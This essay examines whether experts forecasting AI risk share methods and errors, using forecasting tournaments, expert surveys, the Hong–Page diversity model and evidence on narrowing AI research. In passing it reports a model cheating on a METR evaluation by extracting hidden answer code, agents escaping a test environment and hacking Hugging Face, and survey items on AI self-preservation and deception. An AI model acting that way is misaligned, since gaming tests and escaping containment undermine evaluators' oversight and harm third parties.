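The medians for the separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole. The gap between the two sides nearly closes over a thousand years, mostly because those forecasts cover a wider set of outcomes. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 167 times the sceptics', but for any severe outcome before 2100 it was less than five times as high. Even over the whole period, at least three quarters of the concerned group were more pessimistic than the median sceptic. Nobody has shown that people can forecast anything a thousand years ahead.

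Still, these answers suggest that some of the dispute is about speed. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work (median 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median year in which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and societies might choose not to use the most powerful systems. Two people who expect the same sequence of events but disagree about how long it will take have similar perspectives, even if their forecasts for 2100 are far apart.

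### Different starting points

The last explanation in Rosenberg and colleagues' report is that the two sides see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the arrival of a more intelligent species, when humans spread across the world and large mammals died out on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems doing something dangerous.

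Sceptics and concerned participants both used historical frequencies and chains of argument. One concerned participant revised a forecast after learning more about how often other species, including large mammals, had died out after humans appeared. Sceptics used chains of argument when they objected that extinction would take many steps, each with its own probability. The two sides differed in which past events they thought were similar to the arrival of advanced AI, and in whether they thought survival or disaster was the outcome that needed explaining.

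Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also questioned whether the groups really differ in how far they trust long arguments. One said the concerned participants might rely on such arguments only when the subject is AI, which could be special pleading. Another suggested that their position forces them to argue this way, because someone who predicts an unprecedented event has to explain how it could happen, while someone who doubts it can point out that it never has. If that is right, people's methods may follow from their conclusions, and the difference could disappear on a subject where the sceptics predicted a break with the past. The Institute lists this among the questions it would like to study.

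### Tool or agent

Hardly any ordinary AI researchers took part in the collaboration, but they were the majority in the survey that Severin Field reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. About two thirds of its 111 respondents were academics. Field argues that AI experts hold one of two views. People with the "controllable tool" view think future AI will have no goals of its own, that we can switch it off if it misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view think advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

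If experts really do divide in this way, they have different perspectives in Hong and Page's sense. Someone who thinks of AI as software will look for bugs and careless users. Someone who thinks of it as more like a new species will look for signs of deception. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for six of them:

| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
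|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
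| Existing machine learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Of the statements, the first two are the most about what kind of thing AI is. AI safety researchers and academics differ by only about half a point on one of them and a third of a point on the other. The gap is more than three times as large on whether we can turn AI off and whether people exaggerate the risks. So the groups differ more in their conclusions than in their basic picture of AI.

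The evidence for two camps is a correlation: people who agreed with one "tool" statement tended to agree with the others. But height and weight are correlated too, and people don't fall into two distinct groups by size. The camps also overlap. In the whole sample, 43% agreed with the "tool" statement that the risks are overstated, and 77% agreed with the "agent" statement that researchers should be concerned about them. Assuming the same people rated both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

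The spread of the answers also counts against a sharp division. The standard deviation would have been 1.41 if respondents had chosen among the five ratings at random, and 2 if half had answered 1 and half 5. The actual standard deviations for the nine statements were between 1.03 and 1.32. Respondents could still be split into two moderate camps, one answering 2 and the other 4, but there is no sign in the survey that AI experts cluster at the extremes.

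The sample is weak too. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. AI safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, which is about ten people at most. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh (1.29 is 9/7, for example), which suggests that the figures in the table come from just seven people. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship programme, in which Field carried out the survey, so the fellowship could explain any similarity in their answers.

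The survey is more informative about what experts know. It covered *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. The idea is central to many arguments for worrying about AI, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or very well. (The survey's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) AI safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about technical concepts in machine learning. Each group therefore had knowledge that the other could use.

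Field suggests that unfamiliarity with safety research may explain much of the scepticism. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, so knowing the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Even this correlation may partly reflect people's choice of career, since AI safety researchers learn these terms at work and usually enter the field because they are worried.

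Respondents also read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. A vivid account of AI's near future changed their views about as little as an ordinary news article did. Field takes this as a sign of robust worldviews, but only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, which is too few to detect a small effect.

Field quotes the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who describes the experts' methods more directly. Steinhardt distinguishes two approaches. Experts using an engineering approach start from problems in existing AI systems and ask which will get worse, while those using a philosophical approach start from very advanced systems and use thought experiments. These are different ways to search for dangers, so an expert who uses one could get stuck where an expert who uses the other would not. But the survey measured people's beliefs, so it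 can't show how many experts use each approach.

### Different readings of the same evidence

The AI safety researchers in Field's survey were much more inclined than the academics to think that existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence. Carla Zoe Cremer, one of the two critics who cited Hong and Page against the existential risk field, had earlier studied disagreement on a similar question. For a study published in 2021, Cremer interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 about whether deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, could lead to machines that match an average adult at the mental skills needed for economically useful work.

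The optimists mostly expected progress from larger systems, while the pessimists thought new ideas were necessary. Cremer traced the dispute to five open scientific questions, and both sides cited the same five areas to support their views. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) restates the questions. One is whether neural networks' ability to generalise from what they have learned is a reason for optimism. Another is whether deep learning requires, and can support, learning by acting in a real environment. The other three concern abstraction, explanatory models and whether the ability to plan will emerge.

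The experts Cremer interviewed shared a profession but saw different things in the same results. An optimist might notice how well a network copes with new photographs, and a pessimist how easily a slightly altered photograph confuses it. Together the experts named 40 limitations of deep learning, so they were not all looking at the same obstacle. The interviews took place before OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, and later progress has resolved some of the pessimists' doubts, but even people who turn out to be wrong can add to a group's diversity of method. A more important caveat is that Cremer asked about what AI could do. Researchers with different ideas about how to improve a system may have similar ideas about how it could go wrong.

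### Differences inside each group

The collaboration also provides some evidence about differences within each group. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how they would view the risk if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

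| Growth of more than 15% would mean | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 5 | 5 |
| Lower risk | 6 | 2 |
| No difference | 0 | 4 |

People in the same group would respond to the same news in opposite directions. If the testers found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, some of the concerned participants would worry more because danger had arrived sooner than they expected, and others would worry less because the tests had worked. Two forecasters who differ only in the numbers they put into the same chain of reasoning would usually agree on whether a piece of evidence raises or lowers the risk.

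The concerned participants were more united on other questions. They all said they would be less worried if the named AI safety researchers halved their estimates, or if there were an accepted theoretical solution to the problem of AI's goals. The concerned group agreed more than the sceptics about the direction of such changes, though this is partly because many sceptics said the events would make no difference to them.

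Conditional forecasts of this kind are fragile. The organisers asked participants twice how likely existential catastrophe would be if, before 2030, AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. The concerned group's median forecast was 37% when participants had about ten minutes and 17% when they had about an hour. Their forecast with no event assumed was 25%, so assuming the events raised it in the first case and lowered it in the second.

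Methods therefore seem to differ both between the groups and within them. The evidence is strongest for the difference between sceptical superforecasters and worried AI safety researchers, who rely on different past events and trust different people. AI researchers disagreed among themselves about how to interpret the results of deep learning. AI safety researchers are the hardest group to judge, because the evidence comes from only some of the eleven concerned participants and about seven people in Field's survey. Their methods may be more alike than their forecasts suggest. If twenty of them all used Carlsmith's six claims, their estimates could range from 1% to 40% even though they were all considering the same source of danger.

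The tournament's records would allow a better test. Researchers could classify the participants' written explanations by whether they relied on a historical frequency, a chain of events leading to disaster, a chain of events leading to survival, or the opinion of someone the forecaster trusts. They could then count the different methods each group used, as one can count the different steps available to a group of Hong and Page's agents.

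## Whether the experts make the same mistakes

Forecasters who use different methods can still all be wrong in the same direction. If all their forecasts are too low, the average will be too low as well. This *shared error* limits a panel that averages its forecasts much as a shared local optimum limits the agents in Hong and Page's model, who can't help one another find a better solution when they are all stuck at the same point.

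Hong and Page's model differs from averaging forecasts when one member of the group knows better. In the model, a single agent who can find a better solution is enough to improve the group's result, because the others recognise the improvement and continue from there. Simple averaging gives a better-informed forecaster no extra weight, so if nineteen forecasters put an event at 5% and the twentieth puts it at 95%, the average is 9.5%. Weak members also do more harm in forecasting, because they can pull the average away from the truth, whereas a weak agent in the model never makes the group's solution worse. The case for adding unusual people to a panel is therefore stronger when the panel is looking for dangers than when it is estimating their probability.

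### What averaging can remove

By Page's identity for averaged forecasts, the squared error of the average is the average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. To see why, write s for one person's forecast, c for the average forecast and θ for the outcome. Each person's squared error splits into three terms:

(s − θ)² = (s − c)² + 2(s − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)².

When we average over everyone, the middle term vanishes because people's deviations from the group average add up to zero. That leaves the variance plus the squared error of the group average.

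The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a real case. In 2022 its participants forecast how well AI would score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the specialists gave a probability of 25% to the result that occurred, and the superforecasters gave 7.2%. With the outcome coded as 1, the sums are:

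- Specialists: (0.25 − 1)² = 0.563
- Superforecasters: (0.072 − 1)² = 0.861
- Average of these two errors: 0.712
- Error of the average forecast, 16.1%: (0.161 − 1)² = 0.704

The variance is 0.008, so averaging removed about 1% of the error. Both groups had erred on the same side.

That test is slightly unfair because probabilities stop at 100%, so no forecast of an event that happened can have been too high. Forecasts of quantities are a better test because they can miss in either direction. Tournament participants also forecast the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The superforecasters' median was $4.50 a kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Averaging the two medians removes only 2% of their average squared error. If the specialists' median had been $10.50, they would have been as wrong as the superforecasters but in the other direction,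 and the average would have been exactly right.

More variety in the forecasts does not guarantee a better average. Suppose a third group had given the MMLU result no chance. The variance would rise from 0.008 to 0.011, but the squared error of the average would also rise, from 0.704 to 0.797, because the new forecasts would add more error than variety. A crowd with large diversity can still be badly wrong if its average error is large enough. Romaniega, in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, accuses Page of overlooking this in a lecture, where Page said that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its diversity is small. Romaniega acknowledges that Page gets the point right in a later book, *The Diversity Bonus*. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) likewise stresses that the identity guarantees only that the average forecast does no worse than its contributors do on average.

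A related formula covers the fourth premise of the argument against the experts, that adding more of them helps little. Let v be the typical squared error of one forecaster, and r the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, counting a bias they all share as correlation. The expected squared error of an average of n forecasts is

v × (r + (1 − r)/n).

Twenty forecasters reduce the error to 5% of v if their errors are unrelated (r = 0), but only to 52.5% if r is 0.5. With r at 0.5, even a hundred forecasters reduce it only to 50.5%. So the premise holds for forecasters whose errors are strongly correlated, whatever their methods.

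### Why similar interpretations produce similar errors

Hong and Page later studied where such correlations come from in *Interpreted and generated signals* (2009), which distinguishes two sources of private information. A generated signal is like a reading from an imperfect instrument, and two instruments can have unrelated errors. An interpreted signal is a prediction someone makes from some features of a situation while ignoring others. Hong and Page show that when interpreted signals are independent, their correctness is negatively correlated, so one person is more likely to be right when another is wrong.

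Suppose, for example, that a new product succeeds if at least two of three factors are favourable: its price, its quality and its timing. Each is favourable half the time, independently of the others. Three analysts each look at a different factor and predict success if it is favourable. Each analyst is right 75% of the time. An analyst is wrong only when her factor differs from the other two, and then the other two analysts are both right, so a majority vote is always correct. If the analysts' errors were independent, the majority would be right 84% of the time. If all three analysts looked at the price, they would all be wrong at the same time, and the majority would be right only 75% of the time.

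*Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012) uses this framework in a simulation where agents learn which features to consider. Agents who consider identical features make perfectly correlated predictions. Some agents worked alone, while others could copy the model of anyone who had earned more. Agents were paid either a fixed sum for each correct prediction or a share of a pot divided among everyone who was correct, which paid best when most agents were wrong. The groups predicted best when their members worked alone and shared a pot, although these arrangements produced the least accurate individuals.

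Forecasting tournaments tend to do the opposite. They reward individual accuracy and let participants read one another's reasons, and reciprocal scoring rewards participants for predicting what others will say. Teamwork made forecasters more accurate in the Good Judgment Project, but that is compatible with the simulation, where what was good for individuals could be bad for the group.

However, the simulation assumes that agents have plenty of experience, since they judge a feature by reviewing up to 300 past outcomes. Experts have no past arrivals of advanced AI to learn from, so even those who look at different features of the problem may all misjudge what those features imply. Different perspectives make shared error less likely but can't rule it out.

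### What the tournament's forecasters got wrong

On the 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025, the largest shared errors were about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that occurred.

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
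| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results had been independent, the specialists' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. But all four depend on how fast language models improve, so they were far from independent. If progress fast enough for the olympiad gold guaranteed the other three results, the chance of all four was the same as the chance of the gold, which was 8.6% for the specialists and 2.3% for the superforecasters.

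The participants were too optimistic about some technologies, including green hydrogen, as we saw, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast for removal in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the specialists' was 0.60 million, while the actual amount was 0.01 million. The two groups erred in the same direction on both climate questions and all four AI questions. The Institute picked these examples because they were surprising, so shared errors look more common here than they were overall.

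Over all 38 questions, the best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Well-educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat either of two very simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

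Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This is the best evidence in the study against the claim that the experts all think alike, because if everyone had given the same forecasts, the median would have been no better than any single participant. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the median did about as well as someone at the 84th percentile. The improvement was more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups.

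It isn't evidence of diverse methods, though. If all the participants had used the same method carelessly, they would have made unrelated errors, and taking the median would have removed many of them. Taking the median also couldn't correct errors that nearly everyone shared. There was only weak evidence that the median forecast beat a forecast of no change, and no evidence that it beat one that extended the trend.

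Participants' accuracy was unrelated to their views on long-run risk. But the accuracy scores cover climate, weapons and disease as well as AI, so they are weak evidence of who understands AI best.

Other forecasters have done better on AI over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes only one benchmark as a clear failure for the 2025 forecasts. This was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suspects from the forecasters' explanations that many hadn't extended the existing trend. Some also expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores for fear of scrutiny. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which appears to describe the same survey, says that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on the companies' revenue and too high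 on how much the public would care about AI. A forecast for the end of the year is easier than one made three years ahead, and by 2025 the rapid improvement of language models was already obvious. Still, these results show that forecasters can stop underestimating AI.

### Forecasting a Millennium Prize problem

In August and September 2025, when the olympiad result was already known, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered prizes for these seven famous problems since 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median forecast for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

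Within fifteen months AI had solved two. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution, and Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

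But the panel's question is still open. The Clay Institute accepts a solution only if it appeared in a qualifying publication at least two years ago and mathematicians generally accept it. Five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI. The new proofs could meet these conditions by the end of 2030, but the Institute took more than seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier.

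These rules make the forecasts harder to interpret. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel, noticed that a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by 2027. He put the chance of a solution counting by 2027 at 2%, and says he had pretty much ruled it out. The median expert put it at 10%, probably because many experts missed the rule or read the question loosely. For 2030, some people with low forecasts cited the waiting period. A forecaster who said 10% might have expected AI to solve a problem quickly and the Institute to be slow.

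However, most of the reasons for low forecasts were about mathematics or AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's report on these questions, found that the doubters often thought the problems needed deep new concepts that existing kinds of AI could not produce. They also noted that people had solved only one of the problems in 25 years. One expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. A different company was the first to solve one of the problems, about two months after his timetable ended.

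Mayland gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median, mainly because of Hassabis's statement. He was surprised that others hadn't given it more weight, but noted that panelists don't all have the same information and that someone who hadn't seen the statement would approach the question quite differently. In Hong and Page's terms, he and the doubters had looked at different features of the problem.

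The panel was divided, with a quarter of the experts giving at least an even chance by 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less. Forecasts were also divided for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the hardest problems by 2030. A median does not show such a minority's view, even when the minority is well informed.

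The useful differences were between individuals, not professions. In its first results from the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute found few differences between experts and superforecasters, and no systematic ones between computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from industry. Replacing half the computer scientists with economists would have changed the median very little. This weakens critics' case for broadening panels by recruiting from more fields, though the experts in all four groups were selected for their prominence in debates about AI or economics, and people from more distant fields might have differed more.

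### Forecasting how long AI can work alone

METR, which tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete. A model's 80% *time horizon* is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that it completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the panel's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what the record would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

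On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median was already too low, and the other two groups' medians were less than half an hour above the result, with more than seven months left in the forecast period.

METR published its latest figures on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months.

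The working-week figure may refer to a success rate below 80%, and models can complete longer tasks at lower success rates. But the superforecasters' figure of 3.5 hours would be right only if the 80% time horizon were less than a tenth of a 40-hour week. If the 80% time horizon has grown at the reported rate since May, it passed eight hours in early October. The median superforecaster had expected that in 2028, and the median expert in 2030.

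Part of the uncertainty comes from cheating. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts. Faisal reports that the models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement, so a panelist who expected AI to struggle with open-ended work could have been right about that but wrong about the benchmark.

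### From faster progress to catastrophe

An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem doesn't by itself prove the panel wrong. But it does favour someone who said 40% over someone who said 20%, by a factor of two. Likewise, the olympiad gold favours the tournament's specialists over its superforecasters by a factor of almost four (8.6% against 2.3%). These factors can be multiplied only if the outcomes are independent, but the mathematical results and the time horizons all reflect the same rapid improvement in AI. There is also a risk of remembering the spectacular cases and forgetting ones like hydrogen, which stayed expensive.

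The early date makes the evidence somewhat stronger. To count by the end of 2030, a solution had to appear by the end of 2028, about 40 months after the survey. If the 20% had been spread evenly over those months, the chance of a solution in the first 12 months would have been 6%. Together with the tournament's results and the time horizons, this evidence makes it likely that most experts and superforecasters shared an error about the speed of AI progress.

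It doesn't follow that they underestimated the danger. In a simple model,

risk of catastrophe = chance that advanced AI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does.

Suppose a forecaster gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving this century and a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Her estimate of the risk is then 2%. If she becomes certain that advanced AI will arrive, her estimate rises to 4%, still only a third of the AI specialists' median in the tournament. By 2026 such a correction would have made even less difference, because the panel's experts and superforecasters already gave artificial general intelligence an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Raising that to 100% would increase their risk estimates by a quarter.

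Speed can also affect the second factor. If advanced AI arrives sooner, people have less time to prepare, and there is more of the century left for something to go wrong. The panel's experts evidently think speed matters, since their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress. But people who underestimated AI's ability to prove theorems may also have underestimated how much it could help researchers make AI safe, and scores on mathematics tests can't settle which effect is larger.

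The common cause of the errors would matter more than the errors. If experts underestimated AI because they expect trends to level off and upheavals not to happen, the same habit could make their estimates of catastrophe too low. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration did start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and AI's progress since then is evidence against relying on that observation to forecast what AI can do. But if the experts only misjudged how quickly larger models would improve, their views on whether such models would harm people could still be sound.

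More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the specialists at 9%. If he has, the two groups will have shared another error about progress, but the second factor will still be untested.

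## Shared training and social ties among the experts

Experts can share mistakes because they learned their subject from the same people or because they talk mostly to one another throughout their careers. Hong and Page's model includes neither cause. Its top group ends up alike only because its members are selected for ability. If training or social ties make AI risk experts alike, critics could be right that the experts are too similar but wrong about why, and choosing experts by a different measure of ability would not solve the problem.

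### Whether AI research has narrowed

Most AI researchers now work with deep learning, which took over the field after a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of how researchers test AI systems, reports that several rival methods faded quickly from around 2014. It summarises Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmarks helped drive them out. Deep learning systems reliably score better as they get bigger, so researchers who need a record score to publish well have little reason to try a new method instead of improving the proven one.

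Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for this in the papers themselves. They collected AI papers posted to a large public archive up to August 2020 and used software to sort the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics. One of their three measures of diversity takes every pair of topics and adds up

share of the first topic × share of the second × distance between them.

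The distance between two topics is small when they often appear in the same papers. If a field has two equally popular topics at a distance of 0.8, the measure is 0.4 (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, counted twice, once for each order of the pair). It falls to 0.14 if one topic takes up 90% of the field, and to 0.1 if the topics stay equally popular but the distance is only 0.2.

By this measure, AI research became much more diverse after 2012, stopped diversifying in about 2017 and may then have begun to narrow. The measure mostly reflects subjects, which may explain why diversity rose just as deep learning was taking over. A laboratory that applies deep learning to photographs and one that applies it to speech count as different, although they use the same technique. Researchers' methods could therefore have become more alike while the number of subjects grew.

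Klinger and colleagues also compared institutions and found that, in random samples of 1,000 papers, those with company authors were less diverse on every measure. Google, Microsoft, Stanford and MIT were among the narrowest organisations after allowing for how much they published, though these estimates were very uncertain. Papers with a company author averaged 26 citations, compared with 14 for other papers, so a survey that picks experts by their citations will tend to draw on the narrower part of the field. These findings don't show that companies caused the narrowing, since companies may prefer topics that were already popular.

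Newer data also support this. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines, measuring how much vocabulary pairs of papers shared each year. Computer science papers grew more alike at an almost constant rate, while papers in physics and mathematics did not. The trend began well before large language models became popular in late 2022, and the researchers attribute it to the discipline converging on deep learning and generative AI.

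But computer science includes much besides AI, so its papers could have grown more alike just because more of them are about AI. If AI's share of the papers rose from 20% to 50%, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would rise from 4% to 25%, even if AI researchers were as varied as ever. Stock wording can also make papers look more alike than their content is. Biomedical papers seemed to be losing diversity too, but much of the decline disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues filtered out 105 stock phrases about such things as licences and authors' contributions.

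In 2024, large language models overtook reinforcement learning as the most common topic across the AI conferences studied in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). At ACL, a leading conference on language processing, the number of papers about large language models rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025.

AI researchers also share benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, found that more than 150 organisations had released large AI models by 2024, but that influence over benchmarks was highly concentrated. They scored institutions by how often people cited their benchmarks or bookmarked the software. The Gini coefficient of these scores was 0.89, on a scale from 0 (all institutions have equal influence) to 1 (one institution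 has it all). The exact figure is doubtful because they used a language model to infer authors' institutions and didn't merge different names for the same institution. Still, researchers who all judge AI by the same few tests could miss a danger that those tests don't measure.

Companies directly fund only a small part of this research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share acknowledging company funding peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in the data. The paper calls industry-funded research increasingly insular, but the difference is slight: it cites other industry-funded research 2% more often than research with other funding. Acknowledgements understate companies' influence because much of it comes through employing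 researchers.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Shared training has not led Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun to agree about the risk of an AI catastrophe. LeCun did postdoctoral research with Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) recounts that LeCun and Bengio helped found a deep learning conference in 2013, and that all three wrote a review of deep learning for *Nature* in 2015. The three also shared a Turing Award.

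Yet LeCun is now the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned about AI's risks, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He told her he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Hinton puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the coming decades at 10% to 20%, a figure he repeated to the *Guardian* that autumn, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview.

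Hinton and LeCun disagree about the significance of an incident in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hinton sees the incident as something that had been pure science fiction a few years earlier. LeCun says the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do, and he blames a leaky and badly designed test environment.

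Hinton and LeCun describe AI systems in similar ways but draw different conclusions. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes Hinton as saying that the main concern of AI systems is to achieve whatever goal people give them, and LeCun says much the same about the agents. Hinton infers that a system could adopt subgoals that lead it to get rid of people, even if no human wants that, while LeCun infers that better engineering can prevent accidents. LeCun also expects AI to improve gradually in many areas, without a superhuman system appearing suddenly, and thinks that today's systems understand too little about the physical world.

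Three people are a tiny sample, and they are famous as a trio partly because they disagree. Their disagreement shows that people with the same training can reach different conclusions, but it doesn't show that they use different methods. Training also can't explain the timing of Hinton's warnings. He had worked in the field for decades when he first put the chance of a catastrophe at about 10% in 2023, the year he left Google.

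If the experts' training left them with a common blind spot, it probably concerns subjects none of them studied. Whether an AI system could kill most of humanity depends partly on weapons, epidemics and how governments respond, and an expert on neural networks has no special knowledge of these. Superforecasters, who became known for forecasting geopolitical events, may know more about how governments behave in a crisis.

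### Effective altruism and the AI safety field

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. A reader quoted these figures from the full report in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on the movement's online forum.

The figures show that the experts had more contact with the movement, but not how that contact affected their views. Someone who went to one meetup out of curiosity counts the same as someone who works for an effective altruist charity. The 42% also covers specialists in every kind of risk, so the share among AI specialists could be higher or lower. A better test would compare the forecasts of AI specialists who had and had not attended a meetup.

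There is some evidence that the experts weren't just repeating the movement's best-known estimates. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is one of the movement's central texts, put the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1% between 2021 and 2120. The tournament's nuclear specialists gave a median of 0.55% for extinction from nuclear war by 2100, more than five times as high, even though extinction is a narrower outcome and the period is shorter. However, the nuclear specialists may have had weaker ties to the movement than the AI specialists.

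In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue that building a community and producing knowledge reinforce each other in AI safety. They studied the field's online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. For example, a student might read about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from a charity that thinks it the world's most pressing problem, enter an essay competition, and end up working with people who took the same path. The study is qualitative, so it doesn't show how many AI safety researchers entered the field this way or whether other young fields differ.

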